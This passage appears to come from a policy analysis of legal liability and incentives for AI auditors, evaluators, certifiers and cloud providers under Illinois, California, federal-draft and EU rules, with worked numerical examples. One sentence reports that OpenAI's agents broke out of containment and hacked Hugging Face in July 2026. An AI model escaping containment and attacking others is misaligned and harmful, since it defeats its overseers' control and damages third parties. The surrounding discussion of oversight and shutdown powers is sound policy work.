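But to apply a negligence rule, the court has to know the harm, the cost of checking, how much the checks catch, and how much legitimate activity they block. If intermediaries cannot predict how it will rule, Hamdani expects them to be even more overcautious than the wrongdoers would be, and suggests combining negligence with reduced penalties.

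Courts can reach opposite conclusions about a checker's liability on the same facts. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had assessed PIP as its notified body, the private checker that EU product law required. Victims argued that TÜV should have made unannounced visits, and that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make such visits or examine such records, but left liability to national law. According to Langenbucher, Germany's highest civil court then cleared TÜV, while French courts found it negligent.

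A negligence rule can also lead gatekeepers to spend money proving they were careful. Partnoy says underwriters obtain private legal opinions from both the client's law firm and their own. Investors never see these opinions, which may serve mainly to support the underwriter's defence in court. The SEC tried to clarify what counts as a reasonable investigation by listing the relevant factors in a rule, but in 2001 Partnoy knew of no case in which a court had dismissed a claim because of that rule.

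A regulator can instead set the required checks in advance. EU rules now require the notified bodies that assess medical devices to make unannounced visits. Hamdani compares this approach to requiring shops to ask for identification before selling alcohol. A shop that fails to ask pays the penalty even if the customer is an adult. Because a penalty for skipping a check does not depend on an accident, it can be small enough for a small evaluator to pay. If a required test costs $100,000 and the regulator inspects one evaluation in five, any fine above $500,000 makes skipping the test unprofitable.

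The regulator needs the same information as the court, but sooner. Hamdani leaves open which is likely to do better. Written rules are more predictable while a technology is new, but they may be out of date by the time anyone enforces them. They can also miss part of the problem. New York City, for example, requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools and prescribes how to measure bias. Langenbucher objects that this measure captures only some kinds of discriminatory effect. An auditor that only has to follow the rule has no reason to look for the others.

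### Liability only for known dangers

Some scholars would make an intermediary liable only if it knew about the wrongdoing. This removes the incentive to over-investigate, but Hamdani points out that it also rewards ignorance. eBay reportedly avoided screening auctions before they appeared on its site because what it learned could have made it liable.

Suppose an auditor is liable only if it approves a model that it knows has a risk above 10%. A free test has a 30% chance of revealing such a risk. If the auditor skips the test, it can approve the model and earn $1 million. Running the test would create a 30% chance of having to refuse, an expected loss of $300,000 in fees, so the auditor prefers to skip it. The court also has to establish what the auditor knew, which is difficult when the auditor has deliberately avoided finding out.

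Hamdani would combine this rule with a duty to carry out specified checks. Another solution is to let outsiders supply the knowledge. In the record companies' lawsuit against Napster, the trial court ordered the service to block every infringing file, whether or not it could recognise them. The appeals court made Napster liable only if it failed to remove files that copyright owners had reported. Relying on reports works for copyright because owners know what they own and can search for copies, but the likely victims of an AI accident have no comparable way to find a dangerous flaw before the release.

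### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects intermediaries from liability if they take specified steps. Unlike a duty enforced by fines, it lets them skip the steps and accept the ordinary risk of being sued.

The effect of this choice depends on how much the intermediary has to lose. Suppose the steps cost $100,000, and an intermediary that skips them is strictly liable for a release with a 2% risk of causing harm. A large audit firm would take the steps because it would otherwise expect to lose $20 million, but an evaluator with $2 million in assets would skip them because it would expect to lose only $40,000. For the evaluator, a fine for skipping the steps would work better than strict liability.

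If auditors get immunity for completing a list of steps, the legislature has to know which steps reduce harm enough to justify their cost. If it chooses easy ones, auditors get immunity for doing very little. If the steps cost more than the auditor's fee, the auditor will turn the work down. Whichever steps are on the list, an auditor that has completed them has no legal reason to investigate a new warning sign, unless the immunity ends when it learns of a danger.

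Prosecutors who treat a company leniently because it hired outside compliance experts in effect offer it a safe harbour. Eckstein and Shapira (2024) would allow this leniency only if the experts faced a meaningful threat of liability, or at least had to be transparent about their work. Otherwise a company gains legal protection by hiring a reviewer with little reason to be strict.

### Penalties for wrongful refusals

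Most of these rules penalize an intermediary for approving or serving clients too often, but the law could also penalize it for turning them away. Hamdani notes that US law instead gives internet companies effective immunity when they remove material they suspect is unlawful.

An auditor paid a flat fee would normally refuse to approve a release with any risk. Suppose it owes $10 million if it approves a release that causes an accident, and $1 million if it refuses a release with a risk below 10%. At a 2% risk, approving costs it an expected $200,000 and refusing costs $1 million, so it approves. At a 12% risk, it can refuse without paying anything. The penalty for refusing gives the auditor a reason to approve low-risk releases, which would otherwise have to come from a fee that depends on approval.

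But a court would have to estimate both the danger and the value of a model that nobody released. A more modest option is to regulate how intermediaries refuse. Hamdani proposes that internet companies notify customers immediately when they remove material, which would let customers respond with evidence and might make the companies less eager to remove it. According to Langenbucher, the EU's AI Act requires a notified body that withdraws a certificate to give reasons and act proportionately. An overcautious auditor can usually find a plausible reason, so such rules would mostly correct careless refusals.

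### When the developer can pay too

If the developer can afford the damages, making the auditor liable as well can make the developer pay for the same accident twice. Suppose a release would bring society $100 million in benefits but has a 4% chance of causing $1 billion in harm, so its expected net value is $60 million. A solvent developer that captures $60 million of the benefits expects to pay $40 million in damages and $1 million for the audit, which leaves $19 million. If the auditor also owes the full $1 billion, its fee rises to $41 million to cover its expected liability. The developer then expects to lose $21 million and cancels a worthwhile release.

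With a $10 million sanction, the auditor's fee would rise by only $400,000, so the overlap would hardly matter. With larger sanctions, the law should deduct what the auditor pays from what the developer owes. Partnoy's proposal already does this, because the gatekeeper pays a share of the client's damages. But a developer that pays less for accidents has less reason to prevent them, unless the auditor charges careless developers more. To avoid this, the auditor could pay only what the developer cannot, which would be up to $600 million for a developer with $400 million in assets.

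The parties may undo any of these arrangements by contract. Underwriters routinely get clients to promise to reimburse them for damages, although the SEC disapproves. These promises are partly why underwriters rarely pay for fraud. A solvent developer could make its auditor the same promise, which would end the double payment but leave the auditor with little reason to be careful.

### Several gatekeepers at once

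A powerful model may need an evaluator's tests, an auditor's signature and a cloud provider's computers. In *Multiple Gatekeepers* (2010), Tuch criticised earlier research for considering one gatekeeper at a time, when several usually work on a business deal and depend on each other.

If an auditor, an evaluator and a cloud provider can each block a release, their wrongful refusals add up. If each wrongly refuses one good release in ten, and their mistakes are independent, together they block 27% of good releases. A sanction that produces a tolerable number of wrongful refusals from one gatekeeper may therefore be too high for three.

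Gatekeepers can also rely on each other too much. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of an accident that would cause $1 billion of harm, and an evaluator and an auditor can each run a $300,000 check that would remove 80% of the remaining risk. Each would owe $10 million after an accident. If only one of them runs the check, it reduces its expected sanction by $400,000, which is more than the check costs. The risk is then 1%. A second check would prevent another $8 million of expected harm, but it would reduce the other gatekeeper's expected sanction by only $80,000, so that gatekeeper doesn't run it.

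Splitting one $10 million sanction between them makes this worse. Each would owe $5 million, so running the first check would save a gatekeeper only $200,000, and neither would run it. Splitting the sanction avoids excessive total payments, but it can leave every gatekeeper with a share too small to give it a reason to act.

Separate duties would help, because each gatekeeper would answer for its own part of the work. Partnoy would similarly limit each gatekeeper's liability to its role, so a company's lawyers would not normally pay for errors in its audited accounts. But courts would still have to decide where each role ends, and some problems may fall outside every role. For example, an evaluator might test one version of a model and an auditor might confirm that the testing took place, while nobody checks that the developer released the same version.

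### The case against strict liability for AI gatekeepers

Langenbucher argued in May 2026 that strict liability, even in a modified form, is a poor fit for firms that check compliance with AI laws. Financial auditors work with settled ideas such as "going concern", whereas researchers still disagree about what "fairness" and "explainability" mean, and AI laws are new, vague and likely to change. The outcome of a lawsuit is therefore hard to predict, which makes insurance expensive. Langenbucher expects gatekeepers to respond with excessive and inefficient monitoring.

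Langenbucher's second argument is that new firms, with little reputation to lose, may find it profitable to attract clients with overly positive certificates.

The third argument is that a customer who sees an AI certificate may assume somebody has checked the whole product, when the auditor had access to only part of the system and tested only for bias. Strict liability could make that auditor pay for a failure it had no opportunity to find.

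Langenbucher also points out that neither the United States nor Germany made auditors strictly liable to investors after its major accounting scandal. After Enron, Congress created the PCAOB and restricted the consulting auditors could sell to audit clients. After the payments company Wirecard collapsed, Germany increased auditors' potential liability to the companies that hired them, but gave investors no new right to sue.

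Langenbucher proposes a two-part alternative. Under the first part, transparency, gatekeepers would publish their testing methods and standards, and summarise each client's result in a certificate or score without revealing confidential details. Langenbucher accepts that competitors could then copy a gatekeeper's methods, and that the industry might settle on poor methods too early.

The second part is governance. Gatekeepers would need to be accredited and independent of their clients, as the EU requires of notified bodies. Clients would have something like an audit committee, a group of directors who deal with the auditor directly so that managers cannot pressure the auditor. For AI, the committee's members would also have to help engineers, lawyers and managers understand one another.

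Supporters of liability can reasonably reply that if new gatekeepers have no reputation to protect, they need some other reason to be strict. Partnoy argues that even established firms will trade their reputations for enough money, and cites lawyers who received up to $1 million for an opinion approving a tax shelter. One tax lawyer said of the firms selling the shelters, "They are buying your good name." Eckstein and Shapira likewise argue that compliance experts raise public expectations while remaining lenient, partly because leniency brings repeat business.

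Unsettled concepts are also a stronger objection to negligence than to strict liability. A court applying strict liability to a $1 billion accident does not have to define a proper safety test. Partnoy and Coffee both favour strict liability for accountants, partly because deciding whether somebody took reasonable care is so expensive. The argument is weaker for a bias audit, where whether there was any harm may depend on what "fairness" means.

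Accreditation does not guarantee careful work either. TÜV was a notified body, the type of organisation on which Langenbucher's proposal is modelled, and it did not discover that PIP was using the wrong silicone. Published methods would show what an auditor was supposed to do, but somebody would still have to check whether the auditor had done it and penalise the auditor if not.

This reply supports some sanction, but not one of the full $1 billion. Langenbucher's warning about excessive monitoring applies much less to a $10 million sanction or to a fine for skipping a required test. If auditors published their methods, liability would also be easier to apply later, because a court could compare a careless audit with how competitors tested similar models, and an insurer would better understand what it was covering.

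## AI auditors and evaluators: their duties and legal exposure

Illinois and California have passed the first US laws on AI audits, and neither adopted any of the liability rules compared above. The Illinois law contains no penalty for auditors, and California relies mainly on the threat of removing them from a register. An auditor's behaviour under such laws depends on what it can withhold, what it could lose by being careless, and what it gains by keeping the developer happy.

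### Illinois: a compulsory audit with no penalty for the auditor

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Its audit rules apply to developers that make the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident.

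From January 2028, each of these developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's framework rules. The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also explain the auditor's methods, list the staff involved, and carry the lead auditor's signature.

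The auditor mostly checks whether the developer follows its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework can get a good report by following it. But the same part of the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor also has to judge whether the developer's public claims about safety were honest.

Developers that skip the audit, break their own framework or make misleading statements face civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover them. The penalties do not apply to the auditor, even if it knowingly signs a false report.

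An auditor could still face a claim under ordinary law, because the act leaves existing duties and remedies in place. A developer could, for example, sue the auditor for breach of contract. The act itself gives accident victims no right to sue, so they would have to persuade a court that the auditor owed them a duty of care.

The act does more to limit financial conflicts of interest. A developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result, and neither party can have a financial interest in the other. An individual auditor's conflicts of interest only have to be disclosed in the report. In the notation used earlier, these rules reduce f to zero but don't change R, the value of future work, because the developer chooses its auditor and can switch to another next year. An auditor that charges $1 million a year and hopes to stay for nine more years would risk losing $9 million by writing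 a harsh report, but would risk nothing under the act by writing a lenient one.

Outsiders may also struggle to recognise a lenient report. The developer publishes a summary and a copy of the report, in which it can redact whatever it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state also receives the redacted copy, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no provision gives officials an explicit right to the full report. However, the developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so investigators might obtain it after an accident, which makes it somewhat easier to trace a failure back to the auditor.

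The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have demonstrated competence, but it doesn't create a licence or name anyone to approve auditors. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that does not exist. The auditor in the twelve-week example tested for too long because its duty was vague and it faced a $10 million penalty. Without a penalty, a vague duty mostly makes it easier for auditors to do very little.

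### California: a register that auditors can lose

California has done the reverse of Illinois by regulating who can carry out an audit without requiring anyone to have one. Legislators had removed audit requirements from several bills, including SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set up the auditing profession before any audit requirement.

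From January 2029, California's AB 1405 will allow only registered auditors to sell or conduct "covered" audits, which assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluator that only tests whether a model can help with a cyberattack may therefore fall outside the law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, and the state's Government Operations Agency can investigate. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the Attorney General.

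The independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois in some ways. Mondaq explains that an auditor cannot evaluate its own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the audit's subject at the developer within the previous 12 months, and that it must keep its records for ten years. But the final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the developer only while they are working on the audit, whereas an earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterward. An auditor who hopes to be hired therefore still has a reason to be lenient.

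Removal from the register is a serious threat, because the auditor would lose all of its covered work in the state. Whether it is enough to make the auditor refuse approval depends on how much of that work comes from one developer. Suppose investigators trace one failure in five to the auditor, and removal is the only sanction. If one developer provides more than a fifth of the auditor's future business, the auditor loses more by offending that developer than it expects to lose by approving something certain to fail. If the chance of failure is 10%, the auditor refuses only if the developer's share is below 2%. A specialist in frontier models could hardly stay below that, because it has only a few possible clients.

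AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its rules if they meet certain conditions, but the state's Board of Accountancy investigates any violation. A careless AI audit could therefore damage an accounting firm's much larger accounting business. This risk should make accounting firms stricter than specialist AI auditors, though not necessarily better at judging models.

The second law, SB 813, creates a higher tier of auditors. The Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets IVOs charge developers market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs that take into account failures to follow standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity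 lapses. The list does not include excessive strictness, but the agency must also consider conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's objectivity or competence.

Neither designation nor registration prevents a developer from releasing an unaudited model. Under SB 813, developers do not have to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. BSA, the software industry group, still opposed the bill, partly because it considered the safeguards for IVOs' competence and credibility inadequate.

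Newsom then brought some of the dates forward. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by May 2027 instead of January 2028 and finish the main work on the register by December 2027.

### What an audit is worth in court

Earlier drafts of SB 813 protected developers much more than the final law does. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 draft as giving developers civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI. By May, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a certificate created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a court would accept unless the victim proved otherwise. The final law provides only that an audit is "relevant to, but not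 conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.

The difference matters most if certificates are easy to get. Suppose the developer with the $30 million safety programme, which would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 6% to 1%, can pay for the accident and faces a negligence rule. A lenient auditor would certify the developer whether or not it ran the programme. The table assumes that the presumption defeats three lawsuits in five and the final law's rule defeats one in ten, though both figures are invented.

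| Effect of the certificate | Expected damages if the developer skips the programme | Does it spend $30 million on the programme? |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate | $60 million | Yes |
| Relevant, but not conclusive | $54 million | Yes |
| Presumption of reasonable care | $24 million | No |
| Immunity | $0 | No |

The developer stops running the programme once a certificate removes more than half of its liability. This would not happen if the auditor certified only developers that had run the programme. The value of a legal shield therefore depends on the quality of the auditor, and California dropped the strong versions of the shield before it had any registered auditors. A developer with only $400 million in assets would skip the programme with or without the shield.

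The final wording makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant, whatever the auditor concluded, and leaves a lot for courts to decide. Mondaq considers the meaning unclear but thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A victim's lawyers would presumably also want to show the jury any problem the auditor found and the developer ignored. A developer that expects bad findings may therefore prefer a lenient auditor, or no audit.

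### The recommendations of November 2026

Newsom also asked state officials and four outside experts to recommend stronger laws. One of the experts was Gillian Hadfield, whose earlier proposal for private regulators came up in the dispute over IVOs. Their 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the report's main proposals: the state would set baseline standards, companies would have to undergo independent testing while they train, develop and deploy their models, and officials could order a company to shut down a model immediately in an emergency.

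Licensed IVOs would do the testing. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that they would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators unredacted findings, which would close the main gap in the Illinois law. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise.

The experts also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to evaluations, so that developers no longer choose their own. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Assignment would remove most of that pressure, as it did in Gujarat, but legislators would have to set the penalties at the same time so that auditors don't become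 too strict.

Another recommendation, a state surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors, works against the rest. The money would go to CalCompute, a public cloud computing project. Takáts proposed charging banks for the reports they file with the authorities because they were filing too many. AI auditors are more likely to test too little, so making testing more expensive seems a mistake, although a small surcharge might not matter much.

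If officials had the power to shut down a model, an IVO's report could lead them to block a release, though the IVO still could not block one itself. Their order would take effect at once, before a court reviewed it. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model, and would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. These limits would protect developers from some false alarms, but an IVO that faced a large fine for staying silent could still report every faint suspicion, as Takáts argues banks do.

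None of this is law yet. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), the plan also aims to ensure that auditors assess risks accurately rather than just put on a show of regulation. Accuracy is harder to require by law than independence, because someone has to know what an accurate assessment would have found.

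### The federal draft

A federal bill could replace this mixture of state rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), and large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year.

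Under the federal draft, an IVO would check whether the developer complied with the act and whether its framework was adequate. An Illinois auditor can pass a developer that keeps weak promises, but an IVO could report that the promises were too weak. Assessing adequacy requires much more judgment than checking compliance, so two careful IVOs could easily disagree. A developer that can choose its IVO therefore has more to gain by looking for a lenient one.

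Developers would have to give IVOs prompt access to unredacted records and to staff. The Center would review the IVOs' results, refer problems to the Attorney General or another agency, and suspend or revoke the licences of IVOs that broke the rules. As in California, the threat to an IVO is the loss of its business. The Center would at least see every IVO's results and could notice if one almost never found a problem.

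Illinois's act already anticipates a federal law of this kind. It lets a developer comply by following federal rules that the state has designated, provided that these rules include independent audits at least as strict as the act's own. Other states are moving more slowly. Virginia has told officials to study IVOs, and Ohio legislators have proposed a scheme for them. TechNet, a technology industry group, objects that companies could face several incompatible sets of best practices.

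### Certifiers in Europe

In the EU, a notified body can keep some high-risk AI systems off the market by refusing them a certificate they need under the AI Act of 2024. These are mainly biometric systems whose makers have not followed official standards, and AI in products that already needed an outside check, such as many medical devices. Makers of most other high-risk systems, including software that screens job applicants, assess their own systems. General-purpose models do not need a certificate, so no notified body can stop the release of a frontier model.

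In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to as late as August 2028.

Unlike the Illinois act, the AI Act allows fines on evaluators. A notified body that breaks the rules on independence, competence or assessment procedures can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower if it is a small or medium-sized firm. A testing company with €2 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and one with €2 million up to €60,000. The fine does not require an accident or depend on the size of the harm.

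Victims may also be able to claim damages, as in the breast-implant cases against TÜV Rheinland. The manufacturer had gone bankrupt, so many of the women with the implants sued TÜV, its certifier, instead. Since German and French courts disagreed about whether TÜV had been careless, a certifier's expected liability can depend heavily on where the victims live.

Suppose a notified body earns €100,000 by certifying an AI medical device that might do €1 billion of harm, half of it in countries whose courts would make the certifier pay. The certifier expects to owe €500 million if the device fails, so if it could pay that much, it approves the device only when the risk of failure is below 0.02%. If no court would make it pay and it faces only a €60,000 fine, it approves the device whatever the risk. The certifier can therefore be far too cautious or not nearly cautious enough about the same device,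 and it may not learn which country's approach applies until years after signing the certificate.

The case against TÜV also depended on what a careful certifier would have done. The victims could point to concrete steps, such as visiting unannounced or checking invoices for silicone. A person injured by an AI system would have more trouble naming the test that a careful certifier would have run.

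### Evaluators who work inside the developers

Some evaluators have no statutory role and work under contracts with the developers. OpenAI's embedded assessors, described earlier, are an example. They cannot block a release, but they can withhold a favourable public report, which is worth something to a company whose customers and regulators are worried about safety.

AI evaluators' legal exposure comes mostly from revealing confidential information. An evaluator that does so can expect to lose its access and may be sued for breach of contract. One that misses or understates a serious danger has usually broken no promise to the public and risks only its reputation.

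Evaluators also need help from developers that does not look like payment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A small nonprofit would struggle to pay for that much access itself. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

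Anthropic's proposed policy framework, released in June 2026, would deal with part of this problem. Evaluators would have access to a developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report. They would then publish a review covering the report's quality, any major claim they disagree with, and whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. They would have to keep secret only confidential information, so they could criticise the developer's conduct during the review.

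Illinois could usefully adopt the review of redactions. An Illinois auditor sees the full material but has no formal say in what the developer removes from the published report. If auditors had to comment on the redactions, a developer could not hide a bad finding without the auditor mentioning it.

Anthropic's framework would also have governments explore licences for evaluators and either fund the evaluators or arrange pooled funding. In an essay published with it, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, went further and argued that a model's release should be blocked or reversed if it fails to meet high safety standards. Engadget's *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models* reports that in September Amodei called for companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Such access helps evaluators find problems, but it also makes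 the threat of losing it more serious.

The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the checker can withhold | What it can lose by being careless | What it gains by pleasing the developer | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | A finding that the developer complied | Reputation, and any damages under ordinary law | Next year's audit | Too lenient |
| California's 2026 laws | A signed report on a voluntary audit | Registration or IVO status | Repeat business | Too lenient if one client dominates |
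| California's recommendations | A favourable report to the regulator | Licence | Little, if the state assigns the work | Unclear until the penalties are known |
| Draft federal act | A finding that the developer complied and its framework is adequate | Licence | Two reviews a year | Too lenient if revocation is unlikely |
| EU AI Act | A certificate that some products need | Fines, designation and, in some countries, damages | Fee and later work | Too cautious for rich certifiers, too lenient for small ones |
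| Contracts with developers | A favourable public report | Reputation | Continued access and work | Too lenient |

### Should auditors face legal consequences?

Some of the strongest demands for holding auditors responsible have come from the technology industry. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other business groups opposed AB 1405 in a letter that the Assembly committee quotes. They wanted a framework that exposes auditors to "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence, protects companies' secrets, and sets clear standards for courts and the public to use in evaluating audits.

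It is reasonable to demand that auditors face legal consequences, since they see a developer's most valuable secrets and can damage the developer with a false accusation. But the effect of those consequences depends on who can sue. The threat of lawsuits from accident victims gives an auditor a reason to be stricter. If only the developer can sue, the auditor has a reason to be more lenient, because the developer will complain about unfair criticism but not about unfair praise.

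Suppose an auditor is 80% sure that a developer has broken its own framework. If the auditor reports the breach and is wrong, the developer can sue for $5 million, so reporting has an expected cost of $1 million. Staying quiet costs the auditor nothing under the Illinois act. If the state introduced a penalty for unreported violations and caught one in five, the penalty would have to exceed $6.25 million before the auditor preferred to report. The real figure would be higher, because reporting would also lose the auditor future fees.

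A legislature could protect auditors from lawsuits over findings they reached honestly, while keeping them liable for leaking secrets or inventing results. Complete protection would go too far, because a careless false accusation can do a lot of damage.

The main objection to negligence liability is still the lack of settled standards, and the business groups themselves called the field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" in their letter. If uncertainty about standards made insurance expensive, as Langenbucher expects, small evaluators would be the first to leave the market.

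Some misconduct is easy to define without such standards. A legislature could penalise an auditor that reports tests it never ran, hides a conflict of interest or signs a statement it knows to be false. These penalties would give a careful auditor little reason to test defensively, since it can avoid them by being honest. Illinois could add them without waiting for the profession to mature. Whether an auditor chose the right tests is harder to judge, and heavy penalties for choosing the wrong ones would be premature.

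### How over-caution would appear

If legislators raise auditors' liability, the easiest way for an overcautious auditor to protect itself would be to qualify its opinion, for example by writing that it could not confirm how well the developer's safeguards work. Higher liability is unlikely to lead to many blocked releases, and an Illinois auditor has no power to block one.

Suppose a clean report carries a 3% chance that a violation later comes to light and costs the auditor $10 million. Adding a caveat removes this expected cost of $300,000. If the caveat would only annoy the developer and cost the auditor $50,000 in future business, the auditor adds it whenever the chance of a violation coming to light is above 0.5%. If it would cost $1 million in future business, the auditor adds it only when that chance is above 10%. Once every auditor uses the same caveat, developers stop objecting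 to it, so auditors lose almost no business by including it and put it in every report, whatever the risk.

When auditors put a caveat in every report, readers learn nothing from it, just as the government learns nothing from a bank that reports every transfer. This is a loss even when no model's release is delayed. Some caveats are honest, however. AB 1405 requires auditors to describe the limits of their work, and a report that mentioned no limits would be hard to believe.

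Extra testing would be less harmful under the Illinois audit than in the twelve-week example, where delay cost the developer $1 million a week. The audit is annual and developers do not have to wait for it before a release, so they would avoid that cost. Each week after the sixth would then cost $50,000 and prevent up to $200,000 of harm, so all twelve weeks could be worthwhile. The gain would be smaller if testing took up a lot of the developer's staff time, or if the model caused some of the harm before the auditor found the problem.

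Letting developers release a model before the audit also makes the audit less useful, because the auditor may examine the model's safeguards months after millions of people have started using it. A law that made developers wait for the auditor would prevent more harm, but it would also bring back the $1 million cost of each week's delay.

Auditors might also refuse the work. Large accounting firms have the most to lose and could decide that a few AI clients are not worth the risk. That would leave the audits to smaller firms, which fear liability less because they could not pay a large judgment anyway. At first, it would be hard to tell whether a firm refused an AI audit because it feared liability or because it lacked the expertise.

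If every auditor refused, as the credit-rating agencies did in July 2010, Illinois would probably not see a freeze like the one in the bond market, because the act does not make a completed audit a condition of releasing a model. A developer without an auditor would face a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation, at most 0.2% of its annual revenue, but could still release models. A law that required an IVO's approval before release would be much more vulnerable, because a handful of licensed IVOs could stop every large developer at once by jointly refusing.

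## Cloud providers: their duties and legal exposure

A cloud provider, unlike an Illinois auditor, could stop a developer that rents its computers. US law so far imposes almost no duty on cloud providers to use that power against dangerous AI development, but it increasingly penalises them and their suppliers for renting advanced chips to Chinese companies.

### The case for using cloud providers

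In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues made a detailed case for regulating AI developers through the companies that supply their computing power. Developers train the most capable models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can afford to build the data centres that house them, so a regulator that works through those companies can reach many developers at once. A provider could look only at customers whose AI projects cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and ignore the thousands that run websites.

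Heim and colleagues want providers to protect models from theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify customers' identities and activities, and in some cases cut off customers that break the rules. They compare this role to that of airlines, which must check passengers' identities and sometimes deny them boarding.

Cloud providers' incentives differ by task. They already spend heavily on security because customers want their models protected. But no customer wants to be cut off, so providers will rarely cut one off unless they have a legal reason to.

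In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, proposed that US cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities (*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, providers would have had to investigate anyone who owned at least 25% of a foreign customer. They would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a highly capable model.

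The technology think tank ITIF objected in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposal could damage foreign customers' trust in American providers, and that the government had not shown how the checks would prevent misuse. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, after President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement. No final version appears to have followed.

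California came close to giving cloud providers a duty to act. SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required companies that operate large computing clusters to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train one of the most capable models, and to be able to shut down the computers that customer was renting.

### Renting chips to Chinese companies

US export controls stopped companies headquartered in China from buying the most advanced AI chips, but those companies could apparently still rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider does not ship anything to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for the chips fell in China and rose in nearby countries, where companies built data centres to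 serve Chinese customers.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate rented computing power as it regulates exports (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November. Also in January, BIS loosened its controls with a rule in the Federal Register that allowed some chip exports to China, provided the buyer screened remote users. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that in June BIS confirmed that its licence requirement for companies headquartered in China applies wherever the chips are going.

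BIS then acted on rented chips without waiting for the Senate. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has considered public comments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as 19 November.

Exporters of advanced US chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Companies owned by a parent based in one of these countries also count. The limit equals about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 334 of its newer B200s, far fewer than in the clusters that train frontier models. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days,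 until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

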